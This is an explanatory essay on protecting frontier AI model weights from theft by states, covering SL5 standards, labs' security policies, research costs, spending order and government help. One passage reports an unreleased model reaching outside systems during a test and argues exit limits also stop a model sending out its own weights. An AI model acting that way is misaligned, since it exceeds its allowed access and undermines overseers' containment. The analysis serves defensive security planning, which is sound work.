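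The task force says it doesn't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, whether any encrypted link between distant sites can withstand a top-priority state operation, or whether software can reliably recognise malicious material in incoming data. It hasn't set a figure for the outbound cap, and it isn't sure that certification by a company's own security chief would mean much.

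The task force updated the draft in June 2026 but kept it at version 0.1. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled a talk on the draft for a July workshop, alongside talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now building mock data centres in coordination with leading labs. These would be a much better test of the design than further drafting, particularly of whether researchers can still do their work.

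### What the labs promise

Labs' published policies promise much less than SL5. Anthropic first applied its third level of protection, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under the policy behind it, the test was whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers" who tried to steal weights. The scope included employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. But in May 2025, the month of the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Before that, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

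Anthropic thus promised to close the cheaper attack paths but made no promise about recruited employees, one of the reserves that sceptics expect a state to use. The company may still have defences against such employees, but compliance with ASL-3 isn't evidence that a determined state would fail.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reorganized these commitments around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The goals that Anthropic (2026) announced for the roadmap include "moonshot" research into information security, though such goals are less binding than hard commitments. A security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that worries about AI-driven hacking appear throughout the company's latest report, including its appendix on weight security, although hacking isn't one of the policy's four formal threat models.

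OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases safeguards on what a model can do, and requires them during development as well as after release for a model with "Critical" capabilities. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI should say which attackers it does and doesn't plan to withstand, and should at least aim to have SL5 available as an option. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber-attacks. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

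Many AI companies promise to develop protections without specifying them, or use phrases such as "as appropriate" that leave them discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, against risk management practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good security and a short document would score badly.

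California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. This may encourage labs to write vague frameworks, since a lab that names the attackers it will withstand gives the state something definite to enforce. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the cost of building a facility to SL5.

### What security costs research

Besides costing money, security slows a lab's work. Brundage points out that fewer people can contribute to a model if fewer can access its weights, and that researchers who aren't allowed to discuss their methods have fewer colleagues to spot mistakes. He thinks a measure that halved a company's pace, or drove its researchers to a competitor, would be untenable while its rivals are only months behind. He also thinks requiring government clearance for everyone would be unworkable, because so many important researchers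 aren't American citizens.

These drawbacks are why he would concentrate on protecting the weights, which can greatly reduce the output a lab loses to security. If a rule halves the pace of the tenth of the staff who need direct access to the weights, the lab loses roughly 5 per cent of its total output. If the rule applied to all staff, the lab would lose 50 per cent.

RAND's later work on training methods gives this choice some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that weights can stay on a few servers, while methods are spread over laptops, documents, conversations and people's memories. Fully protecting methods against the strongest states might require separate teams that are barred from sharing what they know, a ban on remote work, limits on travel and even living quarters on site. A lab can choose different levels of security for the two, such as strong protection for weights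 and ordinary good practice for methods.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed on the lower levels of protection but not on the costly ones. Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential against states. Neither group is obviously the better judge, because intelligence officers know more about what states can do, while people who run company security may know more about what researchers will tolerate before they leave or ignore the rules.

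Brundage's case is strongest if a rival lacks the computing power to turn stolen methods quickly into an equally good model. American export controls on chips would therefore make his priorities more sensible against China, although the resulting chip shortage also makes better methods more valuable to Chinese labs.

Exit limits may also help against a threat unrelated to foreign states, since a limit that stops a spy from sending a model's weights out should also stop the model from sending them out itself. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after one of its unreleased models had reached outside systems during a test. It also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows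 that containment can delay training, though OpenAI was changing many things at once.

### Three orders of spending

A lab that closes the cheap attack paths first gets protection quickly, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the two lowest levels impose a minimal operational burden. This work also protects customer data and training methods, which an exit limit on weights doesn't. More ambitious measures depend on it too, because an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to raise a limit set in software, switch off an alarm or approve a transfer. Partly for this reason, Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* treats existing security controls as the foundation for AI data centres, though it notes that they don't yet define weights as critical data.

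The case against this order is that a lab may never finish. A company with thousands of accounts and hundreds of suppliers can always find another weak one, so it may spend years in the situation shown in the third row of the first table, where the state still has a 50 per cent chance of success. Managers may also find it easier to report how many flaws they have fixed than whether anyone could steal the weights.

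A lab can address this directly by starting with exit limits and detection. In the example, only the exit limit lowers the state's chance, and a lab can start on it without new buildings. But the cut to a fifth is an invented figure, and a lab would have to hire skilled attackers to find out how well its own limit works. If the lab serves its best model to the public, the limit may have to be too loose to do much. An early limit on one data centre can also give false comfort while forgotten copies of the weights sit elsewhere. And if the lab leaves its login system weak in the meantime, criminals can get in and try to get past the new limit.

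The third option is to start with construction, chips and vetting, because they take longest. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme of this kind. The programme would let the government and industry protect AI systems against the most capable states if that became strategically important, without having to decide now whether it will.

Some invented figures show when it is worth starting early. Suppose a secure site takes three years to build, and planning and first orders cost $100 million. A lab that waits a year and then needs the site spends an extra year with weaker protection. If this adds ten percentage points to the chance of a theft that does $20 billion of harm, the delay costs $2 billion on average. Planning now is then worthwhile if the lab has more than a 5 per cent chance of needing the site. But if the lab counts only its own loss, say $1 billion,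 the delay costs it $100 million on average, and planning now breaks even only if the lab is certain to need the site.

The main objection is that a lab might build the wrong kind of site. Nobody has settled how tight the outbound cap should be or which chips will qualify, and a site designed for today's models may not suit those of 2029. Nor does a site protect models that a thief can take while it is being built. But planning, early talks with chip makers and a vetting programme cost much less than a finished site, and they avoid most of the risk of building the wrong one.

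In *AI Security Priorities*, specialists ranked hardware protection for weights in use fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing them eighth, but neither is among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective. The top three on that list are shared resources, better standards for test attacks, and plans for handling incidents. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells test attacks to labs. They disclose this, and a wider group of participants produced the ranking, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the second place given to test-attack standards.

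For most labs, the sensible order is to close the cheapest attack paths immediately, set an exit limit on the most valuable weights as soon as they know where the copies are, and fund long-lead planning at the same time. Labs should then weigh spending on the remaining cheap paths against spending on a tighter exit limit, without assuming that the paths come first.

### What a government can add

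A security breach can do more harm to the public than to the lab itself, which is an argument for public funding. Brundage wants governments to help pay for research into protective hardware and for openly available designs that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. Any lab could then adopt the results. A company that funded the research alone would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

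Competition also weakens voluntary security, since a careful lab falls behind a careless one. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compare four possible arrangements for AI:

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
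|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements drawn from other industries. They are plausible for state attackers because only the first arrangement makes protection against states a goal for every high-risk developer. That arrangement would include test attacks by the government and the power to suspend a lab's operations. A common standard would also make thieves less likely to switch to another lab when one improves its security. But a foreign lab without such rules could still move faster, and badly chosen rules could slow every domestic lab for little gain.

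Only governments can provide some of the help labs need. A company can check references and interview candidates, but it can't search intelligence files for a false identity. In The Hague, a national intelligence service noticed the Russian team beside the chemical weapons watchdog. *AI Security Priorities* calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with labs and to adapt personnel vetting to people with sensitive access. If only a few dozen employees can access the weights, vetting them is far easier than clearing a whole company, and most of Brundage's objection about foreign researchers doesn't apply.

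The specialists in that paper ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. The threat of punishment might discourage a state that no lab could keep out, but only if someone detected the theft and the government could identify the thief.

### Which decisions depend on the dispute

Both sides should accept basic hardening, because even someone who doubts that it stops states wants to keep out criminals. They should also accept fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, and an exit limit wherever the work allows one. Someone who believes that states hold many attack paths in reserve has the most reason to want these measures, because they don't depend on which path the attacker uses. A sceptic who thinks nothing can hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states should still want them against standard state operations,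 which RAND expects to be far more numerous.

Expensive construction is more contentious, and pessimism about stopping states can be a reason for or against it. A lab that expects states to defeat basic hardening has a strong reason to start on SL5. If it expects them to defeat SL5 too, the ten percentage points in the calculation above fall to zero and the site is a waste of money. The lab would then do better to press for deterrence or to avoid holding weights whose theft would be disastrous.

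The dispute also affects what a lab should do with its next million dollars after it has bought the basics. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance through the best path still open. The lab can close that path, or it can tighten its exit limit and halve the state's chance whichever path it uses. Let *r* be the probability that the state has another path that works equally well. Then

average gain from closing the path = (1 − *r*) × 10 percentage points,

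while the tighter limit gains 5 points in any case. If both cost the same, closing the path is the better purchase only when *r* is below one half.

For a criminal group, *r* may be close to zero, so the lab should keep closing paths. For a state with a top intelligence service, *r* could be 0.9, and the tighter limit would gain five times as much. A lab can't measure *r* from its own incidents because they mostly show the easiest path. A government with good intelligence on that state might be able to narrow the range, and even a rough estimate could change what the lab buys.
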